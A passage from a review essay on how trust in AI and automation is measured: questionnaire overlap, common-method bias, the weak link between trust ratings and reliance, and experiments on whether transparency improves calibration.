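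Evidence that a questionnaire is valid may not apply to the modified version a study uses. By another estimate in the same paper, more than half of publications on trust in AI change the wording of the questionnaires they borrow, and researchers rarely test the altered version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which concerns the Jian scale, warns that such changes can easily spoil a validated measure.

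### Trust scores that include understanding

Körber's scale includes an item on whether people could understand why things happened, and Madsen and Gregor's includes one on whether the system is easy to follow. A question about perceived transparency could use almost the same words, so part of its correlation with the full trust score would come from asking people the same thing twice.

Razin and Feigh grouped together the factors that different questionnaires call understandability, predictability, process transparency or ease of use. Twelve of the 25 multi-factor questionnaires with adequate evidence of validity included such a factor. Across seven sources, these factors had an average partial correlation (which holds other measured factors constant) of 0.47 with direct questions about trust, or 0.52 after an adjustment for publication bias. Both figures are more than twice Atf and Lewis's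 0.196 for explainability, but the correlation varied a good deal between sources and covers ease of use as well as understanding.

An invented example gives an idea of the effect on the estimate. Suppose that questions about understanding make up a fifth of the trust score, as they do if Madsen and Gregor's five topics count equally. Perceived transparency correlates at 0.7 with those questions and, to take an extreme case, not at all with the remaining ones, and the two sets of questions don't correlate with each other. With both sets standardised, the correlation between perceived transparency and the trust score is

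r = 0.2 × 0.7 / √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.17

even though perceived transparency has no link with anything except understanding. In a more realistic case, the two sets of questions correlate at 0.47, and perceived transparency correlates at 0.20 with the questions that really are about trust. The correlation with the full score is then 0.33.

Random assignment doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a heat map raises radiologists' answers about understanding by 0.8 standard deviations and leaves their other answers unchanged. In the extreme case, the trust score rises by 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.825, or 0.19 standard deviations. The experimenter then reports a gain in trust, although the experiment showed only that people understood the explanation.

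If a trust scale includes questions about understanding, it becomes true by definition that better understanding means more trust. Lee and See treat information about process as one of the foundations of trust, which could be a reason to include these questions, but a foundation of trust is an antecedent, not part of trust. Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving the questions out of the score or reporting them separately.

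The Jian scale has no statement about understanding, so it largely avoids the overlap. Some overlap remains, because someone who finds a system open is unlikely to agree that it is deceptive.

### Shared habits and random error

Common-method variance, from moods or a habit of choosing high numbers, can link the two ratings even when their questions have nothing in common.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that each rating reflects three things: the person's real opinion, a habit of answering that affects both ratings in the same way, and random error. In standardised form, with invented loadings,

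rating = 0.8 × opinion + 0.4 × habit + random error

The opinion then accounts for 64% of the variance in the ratings (0.8²), the habit for 16% (0.4²) and random error for the remaining 20%. If the habit and the errors are unrelated to anyone's opinions, the correlation between a rating of transparency and a rating of trust is

observed r = (0.8 × 0.8 × true r) + (0.4 × 0.4)

The opinions contribute the true correlation multiplied by the two loadings. The habit is the same in both ratings, so it adds 0.16 whatever the true correlation is. The random errors are uncorrelated, so they add nothing. If the true correlation is 0.05, the observed correlation is 0.032 + 0.16, or about 0.19.

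When an experimenter sets the level of transparency, the habit affects only the trust rating, and the second term is zero. The observed correlation is then 0.8 times the true one.

| True correlation | Survey (one person rates both) | Experiment (researcher sets transparency) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

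The example shows only that a shared habit could produce a correlation like Atf and Lewis's when the true correlation is almost zero. It does not re-estimate their result or anyone else's, because nobody knows the loadings in those studies. The bias would be smaller if the habit were weaker or if some of the 90 studies were experiments.

The table also shows that surveys can understate a correlation. Random error weakens correlations, and with these loadings it outweighs the shared habit once the true correlation is above about 0.45. Random error matters most when researchers ask only one question about each topic. With no shared habit, a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.18 if they use single questions with a consistency of 0.6, and as 0.27 if they use scales with a consistency of 0.9.

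Correcting for random error, as Yu did, can worsen the bias from a habit of choosing high numbers. The habit makes a person's answers agree with each other, so alpha includes it as consistency. In the example, alpha would be about 0.80 for each scale (64% from opinion plus 16% from habit), and the correction would raise the correlation from 0.19 to 0.24, further from the true value of 0.05.

In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, people who felt more enthusiastic and alert while watching a video also gave the AI a higher trust score (r = 0.41). Judging by the published averages, the contrast between good and bad systems accounts for only about 0.11 of that 0.41, so mood and trust were linked even among people who had seen equally good or equally bad systems. Their mood may have raised their ratings, or their trust may have improved their mood.

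Negative statements partly protect a trust score from people who agree with everything. Such a person will agree that the system is deceptive as well as reliable, and the two ratings mostly cancel once the researcher reverses the negative ones. On the Jian scale, which has seven positive statements and five negative ones, about a sixth of the effect remains. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report separate scores for trust and distrust. This would avoid hiding opposite effects, but it would remove the protection because all seven statements in the trust score are positive. Negative statements don't protect against the effect of mood, which raises agreement with positive statements and lowers agreement with negative ones.

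### Wording, order and the purpose of the study

In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested whether the Jian scale itself could bias people's answers and found that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings.

This kind of skew distorts the pooled estimates less than one might expect. If the scale adds half a point to everyone's score, neither the correlation with transparency nor the difference between two groups changes. But the skew can hide a real gain near the top of the scale, because a radiologist who already answers 7 can't go higher when she sees a heat map. It also makes the level of trust risky to interpret. An average of 5.5 out of 7 might look like overtrust in a mediocre classifier when the score is partly due to the questionnaire.

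The order of the questions may also matter. On the Jian scale, the items about deception, underhandedness and suspicion come before those about confidence and reliability. Razin and Feigh point out that asking about deception can make people suspicious of a system they had not thought to doubt. This would lower the ratings, so it can't explain the positive skew, but it could change the effect of a display. For example, a radiologist who has just read the word "deceptive" might check a heat map for signs of deception.

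Questions about transparency can influence answers about trust if they come first. Someone who has just rated a system as easy to understand may feel inconsistent saying she distrusts it. She may also work out what the study is about, which can bias even a randomised experiment. For example, if three in ten of the people shown a detailed display guess that it is meant to win their trust, and raise their ratings by half a standard deviation to oblige, the difference between the groups grows by about 0.15 standard deviations. Researchers can reduce the risk by asking about trust before anything else, as Scharowski and colleagues did. They can also ask people at the end what they thought the study was for, and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different answers.

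### The case for asking people

Researchers still have good reason to use questionnaires, because trust is an attitude and the most direct way to find out about an attitude is to ask. Scharowski and colleagues argue that a study which records only reliance has not measured trust at all. For example, a radiologist may change her report after the classifier marks a film because hospital rules require a second look at marked films. An observer would be wrong to count this as trust, and asking her would have revealed the mistake. The investment games that Hancock and colleagues suggested have a similar weakness, since how much people invest depends partly on how they feel about risk.

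Researchers can also avoid most of these problems while still using self-report. If an experiment randomly assigns each person to one display, asks about trust first and leaves out questions about understanding, the two measures don't overlap and a habit of answering both in the same way can't inflate the result. These problems are most serious in surveys that collect ratings of trust and understanding on one form.

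### A comparison that would measure the bias

The best test would be a meta-analysis of experiments that varied transparency and measured trust in several ways in the same people. For each experiment, the analyst would calculate transparency's effect on the full trust scale, on the scale without its questions about understanding, and on some behaviour, such as how often people followed the system's advice. The difference between the effects on the full and shortened scales would show how much the questions about understanding contribute. Differences between the scales and behaviour would be harder to interpret, because behaviour also depends on things other than trust.

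To estimate common-method variance, the analyst would also need studies in which some participants rated a system's transparency, others used versions that differed in transparency, and everyone completed the same trust scale. Both comparisons would require each participant's answers to each question, not just published averages.

None of the syntheses discussed so far does this. Yu's comes closest, because it compares trust as an attitude with trust as behaviour, and surveys with experiments, but these comparisons draw on largely different studies. Sargent, Walters and Wickens reported separate effects of transparency on trust and dependence, but they also did not compare the two within the same studies. Razin and Feigh pooled the links between factors inside questionnaires, which shows how closely understanding and trust are related in people's answers, but not how either changes when a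 designer alters the display.

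## Whether trust ratings predict acceptance and reliance

A heat map that raises radiologists' trust scores for a classifier matters to a hospital only if it also changes what the radiologists do. They might follow the classifier more often, check it less carefully, or become more willing to adopt it. Meta-analysts have studied all of these outcomes, but mostly in separate sets of studies.

### Trust and reliance across people

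In 1996, Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it, with operators doing the task by hand when they distrusted the automation. Many researchers have since treated reliance as a measure of trust.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, tested whether trust predicts reliance by reviewing studies that measured both. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so those who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. Patton (2023) reported an earlier version of the review in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. It covered 14 articles and found an average correlation of 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance in reliance. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

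Patton lists all 25 correlations between trust and reliance, eight of which are negative. Patton describes 0.15 as a weighted average, but it matches the simple average of the list. Weighting by sample size gives about 0.16. Half the weight comes from one paper by Chien and co-workers, whose 360 participants are apparently counted three times, once at each of two levels of automation and once more as three groups of 120. Without that paper, the weighted average is 0.10.

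The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from Muir and Moray. Patton gives their sample size as six, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.24 to 0.97.

Random error in the measures probably weakens the average correlation, but not enough to hide a strong one. If the trust ratings had a consistency of 0.8 and the records of reliance 0.6, correcting for this error would raise a correlation of 0.15 to 0.15 / √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.22. In a synthesis of research on AI, Yu found a similar corrected correlation of 0.26 between trust as an attitude and trust as behaviour, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.48.

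The correlation can also depend on which behaviour researchers measure. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured people's trust in an alarm system during training and then recorded their decisions. People with higher trust were more likely to accept the system's green "let pass" cues (r = 0.31), but no more likely to act on its alarms. The radiologist's trust might likewise affect whether she takes a second look at a film marked clear, while she examines every film marked suspicious regardless of how much she trusts the system.

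### Why people rely on systems they don't trust

Self-confidence is one reason people's reliance on automation doesn't always match their trust in it. In Patton's own experiments, people used optional automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. A heat map that helped a radiologist learn to read films better might therefore raise both her trust in the classifier and her confidence in her own skill, without changing how much she relies on the classifier.

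Difficult tasks can also make people rely on a system regardless of what they think of it. Pharmer and colleagues describe people accepting automated advice on a hard task even though they would do better alone, which Wickens and Dixon compared to clinging to a concrete life preserver.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 military aviators in a simulator where automation could take over any of four tasks. Scores on the Jian trust scale did not predict how much the aviators used the automation. They turned it on more often for tasks that changed quickly, such as tracking a target, and followed its prompts more often when their workload was high. A sample of 17 is too small to rule out a correlation as small as Patton's, but the result counts against a strong one.

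Patton expected workload to explain some of the variation between studies, but the evidence was inconclusive. Three usable studies varied workload. As workload rose, trust and response to alerts increased in one study, neither trust nor reliance changed in another, and in the third, people trusted the automation less and looked at it less.

Reliability had a more consistent effect. When experimenters made automation more accurate, both trust and reliance increased. Patton and Wickens estimate that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance, so a designer who looked only at ratings would overestimate the change in behaviour.

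This result is compatible with the low correlation across people. Suppose a more accurate classifier leads every radiologist to trust it more and follow it more. Average trust and average reliance then rise together, even if the most trusting radiologists in each group follow the classifier no more than their colleagues do.

### Trust and watching the automation

People who trust a system may watch it less. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in a project by NASA and Old Dominion University for *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*. They measured how often people looked at an automated monitoring task and separated trust by the three kinds of information that Lee and See describe as its basis: performance, process and purpose. People with higher performance-based trust looked at the task less often,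 but trust based on process or purpose had no such association.

That makes it harder to argue that explanations change behaviour through trust, since explanations mostly provide information about process. But three experiments could easily miss a modest correlation, and none of this shows that explanations have no effect on people's attention.

Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring measured by eye movements, which is stronger than the average correlation between trust and reliance. Patton suggests that monitoring may therefore be the best behavioural measure of trust. There is little evidence for this, because the average comes from three correlations in two studies with 41 people in total. In another study, people had to click to see more information before accepting the automation's suggestion, and those with higher trust clicked more (r = 0.35). Including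 this study weakens the average correlation to −0.14.

### Acceptance of AI compared with a human

There is more research on acceptance. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effect sizes from 136 studies in 61 publications, with more than 119,000 participants. Every study compared people's responses to an AI with their responses to a human doing the same job. The effect size is the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, in standard deviations, so a negative number means people preferred the human.

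Acceptance here covers attitudes, intentions and use. Li and colleagues classed 127 effects as attitudinal, which includes favourable beliefs about an AI and feeling comfortable relying on it. Other studies would count some of these measures as trust ratings. The other 160 effects were behavioural, which includes intentions, choices and first use. Only seven of the 287 effects came from real-world settings, so the synthesis provides little evidence on whether people keep using an AI in their work.

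On average, people slightly preferred the human (d = −0.15, confidence interval −0.22 to −0.08). Individual effects varied widely, from −2.04 to 1.53 (I² = 93%).

Li and colleagues coded whether users could find out what data the AI used (input transparency) and how it worked (process transparency). The table gives estimates from a model that also accounts for the task, the users and the study's methods. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

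| Feature of the AI | Effects with it | Effects without it | Difference in acceptance (d) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen as more capable than humans | 21 | 266 | 0.48 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
| Input transparency | 76 | 211 | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.29 |
| Process transparency | 7 | 280 | −0.26 | −0.62 to 0.11 |
| Reliability (low error) | 78 | 209 | −0.08 | −0.22 to 0.07 |

Li and colleagues conclude that input transparency increases acceptance, but the interval around their estimate of 0.14 just includes zero (p = 0.062). The estimate was 0.22 and clearly significant in a model with only the AI's features. Even if 0.14 is right, the effect is small. A randomly chosen person would accept the transparent AI more than another person accepts the opaque one about 54% of the time. The equivalent figure for a more capable AI over a less capable one is 63%.

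Seven effects are too few to show whether process transparency raises or lowers acceptance, and the interval runs from a sizeable fall to a small rise. Li and colleagues nevertheless tell policymakers that process transparency matters less than disclosing data sources, and warn that strict rules on explaining algorithms could hold back capable systems. The warning may be right, but these seven effects give it little support.

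These estimates compare different studies, so they are observational. Studies that disclosed an AI's data may also have used easier tasks or more familiar systems. The advantage for capability follows partly from how acceptance is defined, since believing that an AI outperforms humans is itself one of the favourable beliefs that count as acceptance. The result for reliability doesn't show that errors are harmless, because people in hypothetical scenarios seldom face the consequences of an AI's mistakes.

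Acceptance was also lower for tasks that involved moral judgement (by 0.20) or sensitive personal data (0.23), and for AI that acted by itself instead of giving advice (0.34). It was higher when participants could earn a reward for good performance (0.36). Input transparency had a larger effect on consumers than on people using AI professionally, so its average effect may overstate the effect on radiologists.

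In Li and colleagues' synthesis, an AI with a humanlike appearance or way of speaking was less acceptable, by 0.38, though this result is based on only 18 effects. In Yu's synthesis, people who saw an AI as humanlike trusted it more. The two syntheses cover different studies, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that whatever raises trust also raises acceptance.

### From transparency to reliance through trust

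If transparency affects trust, and trust affects reliance, one can multiply the two links:

effect through trust = a × b

where a is the effect of transparency on trust and b is the effect of trust on reliance, both in standard deviations. With a = 0.20, close to Atf and Lewis's pooled correlation, and b = 0.40, the result is 0.08.

Yu found a correlation of 0.40 between trust and the intention to rely on an AI. The result is smaller when calculated with the published figures for behaviour. Suppose that radiologists differ in how often they follow the classifier, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that half of them get a heat map. Going from no heat map to a heat map is then a change of two standard deviations in the heat-map variable.

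| Second link | b | Effect through trust (a = 0.20) | Change in how often radiologists follow the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and intention (Yu) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 2.4 points, if intentions became behaviour |
| Trust and behaviour (Yu) | 0.26 | 0.05 | 1.6 points |
| Trust and reliance (Patton) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.9 points |

The choice of a makes less difference. Yu's corrected estimate for transparency rests mainly on 61 experiments, which averaged 0.25. Multiplying 0.25 by a b of 0.26 gives 0.065, or about two percentage points. The value of b is much less certain. Yu's confidence interval for it runs from 0.04 to 0.48, which allows anything from almost no change to about three percentage points when a is 0.20.

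The calculation treats both correlations as causal effects. Random assignment can justify this for the first link but not the second, because nobody randomly assigns trust. A radiologist who has seen the classifier make good calls may both trust and follow it for that reason. Reliance can also affect trust. Patton cites Sheridan's suggestion that people want to trust what they depend on. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which drivers see how the automation performs, adjust their trust and then change how they use it.

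The calculation also assumes that a difference between people predicts a change within one person. Patton's 0.15 comes from comparing more trusting people with less trusting ones. If one radiologist's trust rose, her reliance might rise by more or less than that comparison implies.

The second link will also vary in strength across settings. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that trust mediates an effect on reliance only when people have a clear choice about depending on the system and face some risk in doing so. A hospital that requires a second look at every film the system marks removes that choice, so b for that behaviour should be close to zero.

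Finally, a × b leaves out any effect of transparency that bypasses trust. A radiologist might look at the highlighted shadow, recognise a tumour and change her report without thinking any better of the classifier. If this happens, b should be the effect of trust among people with the same display:

b = (r₂ − r₁ × r₃) / (1 − r₁²)

where r₁ is the correlation between transparency and trust, r₂ between trust and reliance, and r₃ between transparency and reliance. Suppose that r₁ and r₃ are both 0.20 and r₂ is 0.26. Then b is 0.23, and the effect through trust is about 0.05. The remaining 0.15 of transparency's correlation with reliance comes by other routes.

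Sargent, Walters and Wickens's results suggest that transparency also affects reliance by routes other than trust. They found that transparency raised trust by 0.81 and reliance by 0.45. If the link from trust to reliance is 0.15 to 0.26, the rise in trust would account for a rise in reliance of only 0.12 to 0.21, less than half of what they found. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, but a small effect through trust doesn't imply that transparency has a small effect on reliance.

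### When more acceptance helps

Suppose a radiologist and the classifier disagree about 100 films, so exactly one of them is right about each. At first she follows the classifier on 50. After the hospital adds a persuasive display, she follows it on 70. To isolate the effect of greater acceptance, assume she is no more likely to follow it when it is right than when it is wrong.

| | Correct reports before | Correct reports after |
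|---|---|---|
| Classifier right in 70 of the 100 disagreements | 50 | 58 |
| Classifier right in 30 of the 100 disagreements | 50 | 42 |

After acceptance rises, the figure is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 with the good classifier and 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 42 with the poor one. Acceptance rises by the same amount in both cases, so a survey of acceptance could not show whether the change was a benefit or a harm.

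In Ranes and colleagues' simulator, performance scores rose by about one point for every 10% increase in use of the automation. Patton cites several studies in which people with an automated aid performed worse than the aid would have alone, because they rejected correct advice. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, people with more trust in the alarm system tended to be better at telling cases apart with its help (r = 0.32).

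The negative correlation between trust and performance in Yu's synthesis comes from just two articles. In one, people planned meals with an AI's help, and those who trusted it more followed more of its incorrect predictions. Yu also mentions a study in which people who trusted AI more performed better at work. Such results can differ because the benefit of trusting a system depends on how good it is compared with the person using it.

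### Promoting adoption or supporting judgement

Some researchers study trust and acceptance to get more people to use AI. Li and colleagues aim to help marketers and policymakers "promote (or restrain)" adoption, though most of their advice is about promoting it. They suggest that for tasks that raise moral or privacy concerns, companies may do better to win endorsements from decision-makers than to persuade individuals, who may accept AI once its use is normal.

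This aim is defensible. If a classifier finds tumours that radiologists miss, radiologists' reluctance to use it harms patients. But this argument requires evidence that the classifier is better, which surveys of acceptance can't provide.

Other researchers, including Lee and See, want to help people judge when to use a system. For them, a note that the classifier is weak on bedside films succeeds if radiologists follow the classifier less on those films and make fewer mistakes. Someone who wanted only to promote adoption would count that drop in use as a failure.

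Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, write that their results will let designers elicit higher or lower trust "as they require". A designer could therefore use the results to make people more cautious about a weak system. But the statement leaves open how much trust designers should aim for. Some of the factors they identified have no bearing on how well the AI performs, so using those factors to raise trust would raise it as readily for a poor system as for a good one.

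Patton objects to the emphasis on calibrating trust for a different reason. If trust and reliance are only weakly related, matching trust to a system's reliability won't ensure that people use it appropriately. Patton still thinks trust matters for how people experience their work, since someone who has to depend on a system she distrusts may feel more stress and have less attention for other tasks because she is checking it. The objection is a good reason not to substitute trust scores for measures of behaviour. However, the low correlation comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't show that correcting one person's mistaken trust would leave her decisions unchanged.

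## Whether raised trust follows the system's correctness

If a heat map makes radiologists trust a classifier more, they may follow it more often when it is right, when it is wrong, or both. Neither an average trust score nor an average rate of reliance can distinguish these cases. The pooled effects in Atf and Lewis, in Yu, and in Sargent, Walters and Wickens therefore don't show whether transparency improves calibration.

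### What an average hides

A hypothetical classifier is right about 80 of 100 films. Radiologists follow 70% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. The hospital tries two explanations of the advice. Explanation A raises both rates to 85%. Explanation B raises reliance on right advice to 85% but cuts reliance on wrong advice to 40%. Each film has only two possible answers, so a radiologist who rejects wrong advice reports the film correctly.

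| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 14 | 70 | 62 |
| Explanation A | 68 | 17 | 85 | 71 |
| Explanation B | 68 | 8 | 76 | 80 |

Only B helps radiologists tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but A would rank well ahead in a meta-analysis of reliance because it raises reliance by 15 points, compared with 6 for B.

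A also produces nine more correct reports, but only because the classifier is usually right. With a poor classifier, the same rise in reliance would reduce the number of correct reports. A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that calibration has improved. In B, the radiologists still do no better than the classifier, because they reject 12 of its correct marks. They get 80 films right, the same number they would get by following all of its advice.

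An average can also hide an improvement. Imagine 20 equally large experiments, ten on reliable systems and ten on unreliable ones. Transparency raises trust in the reliable systems by 0.5 standard deviations and lowers trust in the unreliable ones by the same amount. The pooled effect is

(10 × 0.5 + 10 × (−0.5)) / 20 = 0

although the gap in trust between good and bad systems has grown by a full standard deviation. If 15 of the 20 experiments had used reliable systems, the pooled effect would be 0.25, with no difference in how transparency affects anyone. The average depends on which systems researchers happened to test. The prediction interval would reach well below zero, although no display had failed.

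### Measures of calibration

One way to measure calibration is to compare trust in a reliable and an unreliable system, with and without transparency:

change in trust gap = (reliable − unreliable, with transparency) − (reliable − unreliable, without it)

The measure compares average trust scores. A positive result means that transparency made trust more responsive to the system's reliability. Lee and See call this responsiveness "resolution". But trust can also be too responsive, for example if it falls sharply when accuracy slips from 90% to 85%. And no point on a seven-point trust scale corresponds to 80% accuracy, so the measure can't show whether people trust a system the right amount.

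The other approach compares the outputs of a single system:

discrimination = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

In the example, discrimination is zero with no explanation, zero with A and 45 points with B. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, offers a version that separates discrimination from a general readiness to follow advice:

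d′ = z(h) − z(f)

readiness = [z(h) + z(f)] / 2

h is the share of right advice followed, f is the share of wrong advice followed, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A leaves d′ at 0 and doubles readiness from 0.52 to 1.04. B raises d′ from 0 to 1.29 and lowers readiness from 0.52 to 0.39.

Both versions need a comparison group that gets the same advice without the explanation. A skilled radiologist who ignores the classifier will still agree with it more often when it is right, because she is usually right too.

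### A faulty robot that explained itself

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, varied both a robot's reliability and its explanations. They analysed data from 140 people recruited online, each of whom searched a simulated town over three missions. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and meant restarting the mission.

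Some people worked with a robot that was always right, and others with one whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen, so that it called dangerous buildings safe. The robot gave its verdict alone, with a confidence percentage, or with the readings from its camera, microphone and chemical sensor.

| | Verdict alone | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the reliable robot (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
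| Trust in the faulty robot (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Correct decisions, reliable robot | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| Correct decisions, faulty robot | 72% | 92% | 87% |

With explanations, people's trust depended much less on whether the robot was reliable. The gap in trust between the reliable and faulty robots shrank from 2.08 points to 0.03 with confidence percentages and 0.50 with sensor readings. But people working with the faulty robot made far better decisions when it explained itself, and the share of their missions that succeeded rose from 52% to over 90%.

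The published averages allow a rough estimate of what changed. Right advice that people follow counts towards both compliance (the share of advice followed) and correct decisions. Wrong advice that they follow counts only towards compliance, and wrong advice that they reject counts only towards correct decisions. It follows that

wrong advice followed = (compliance − correct decisions + wrong advice given) / 2

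with everything as a share of all decisions. Wang and colleagues put the robot's errors at 16.7%, and compliance with the faulty robot was 74.2% without explanations and 84.6% with confidence percentages. If those figures describe the same set of decisions, people without explanations followed about 78% of the faulty robot's right advice and 57% of its wrong advice. With confidence percentages, they followed about 96% and 28%. This is the pattern of explanation B.

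Wang and colleagues suggest that trust in a faulty robot rose almost to the level of trust in a perfect one because the explanations made the faulty robot more useful. When the camera missed a gunman, the other sensors sometimes picked up signs of danger, so the robot's readings conflicted and its confidence fell. A robot that warns of its mistakes deserves more trust than one that makes the same mistakes without warning. The explanations therefore made the robot more trustworthy, contrary to the trust gap's assumption that an explanation leaves trustworthiness unchanged.

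This complicates the four conflicting experiments on reliability and transparency that Short reviewed. Gegoff and colleagues found a narrower trust gap, which looks like worse calibration. But according to Short, greater transparency in that experiment also made people less inclined to wrongly reject the automation when it was less reliable. In an unpublished study, Short and co-workers found that the gap narrowed similarly for both trust and reliance. Without separate figures for right and wrong advice, it is hard to say whether a narrower gap is good or bad.

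### Trust that changes with the fog

A driver may need to trust the same car more on a clear road than in fog. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a display could help 34 people adjust their trust this way in a driving simulator. For 20 minutes, the car drove itself along a motorway while they searched for targets on a tablet. Visibility varied in four steps between about 90 and 1,000 metres. One group saw a beating heart that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened and the car's sensors became less certain.

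The experimenters repeatedly asked people how much they trusted the car to drive safely, as a percentage. Trust rose by about 16 points for each step towards clearer visibility with the display, but by less than one point without it. People with the display also watched the road more and did less of the search task when the fog was thick.

The car then failed in thick fog with a stopped vehicle ahead, and people had seven seconds to avoid a crash. Those with the display did not react significantly faster, but they steered less abruptly and were 2.8 seconds from a collision at the closest point, compared with 1.6 seconds in the other group.

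People who had the display also reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks even in clear conditions, because they kept checking the heartbeat.

The results are good evidence that trust can follow a display from moment to moment, but weaker evidence that people judged the car correctly. The car drove without fault until its single failure, so people had no errors to check the heartbeat display against, and they might have followed a misleading display just as closely. Everyone also drove the same route in the same order, with thick fog at the end.

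### Following right and wrong advice

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, counted how often people followed correct and incorrect advice. Sixty people supervised a military convoy in a simulator while watching for threats. Over three missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 12 of them right and six wrong. Messages from the commander contained the information needed to spot the wrong ones. One group of 20 saw only the suggestions, a second also saw the agent's reason for each, and a third saw all of this plus the age of the information behind it.

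| | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Trust score (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

When the agent gave a reason for its suggestions, people relied on wrong ones almost two-thirds less, and their reliance on right ones barely changed. Most of this benefit disappeared when the agent also gave the age of the information. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous and encouraged people to let the agent decide.

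Trust was lowest in the group that performed best. Compared with the first group, trust was lower when the display added a reason (d ≈ −0.45) and higher when it added both the reason and the age of the information (d ≈ +0.30). Neither difference was statistically significant, but a meta-analysis of trust would include both and rank the display with the best performance last.

In a second experiment with 60 more people, the map also showed what was happening on the alternative route. People now followed only 17% of the wrong suggestions when the agent gave no reasons, 15% when it gave reasons, and 25% when it gave reasons and the age of the information. These differences were not significant. People needed the agent's reasons less once they could check the advice themselves.

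Explanations of AI classifiers have had less encouraging results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people recruited online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to people's accuracy without it. Each condition had about 100 people. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the answer.

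Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with confidence alone and 88% with highlighting. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, for beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in accuracy when it is right offsets a loss of about five points when it is wrong (0.84/0.16), so overall accuracy can barely change even when people follow wrong advice much more often.

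The researchers also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People followed the AI less in those cases, as good calibration requires, but their overall accuracy still did not improve significantly.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found a similar limit. People predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. In the first experiment, some of the 72 participants saw how often the AI was right about similar cases. This helped them match their trust to the AI's confidence, even when they could use the AI only by handing over the decision without seeing its prediction. This was a demanding test because nobody could follow the AI just by happening to agree with it. In a second experiment, explanations of how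 each attribute contributed to a prediction had no noticeable effect on calibration.

Better calibration did not by itself make the final decisions more accurate, because it improves accuracy only when people have knowledge that the system lacks. Suppose a classifier has low confidence in 30% of films and classifies 60% of those correctly. A radiologist who learns to rely on her own judgment for those films gains nothing if she also classifies 60% of them correctly. If she classifies 75% correctly, overall accuracy rises by 0.3 × 15, or 4.5 percentage points.

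Zhang and colleagues also point to a real case that resembles explanation A. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot deceptive texts with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for people alone. Explanations and accuracy figures made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions became more accurate because the AI was more accurate than they were.

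### Explanations from language models

These experiments used older classifiers. Chatbots now write their own explanations, which can be as fluent for a wrong answer as for a right one. Bansal and colleagues created a similar situation with logic questions. No software could then write suitable explanations, so the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for every option. When the AI chose a wrong option, participants read a plausible argument for it.

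Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how people judge language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They measured a calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's confidence in it, and a discrimination gap, the difference in how well people's confidence and the model's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

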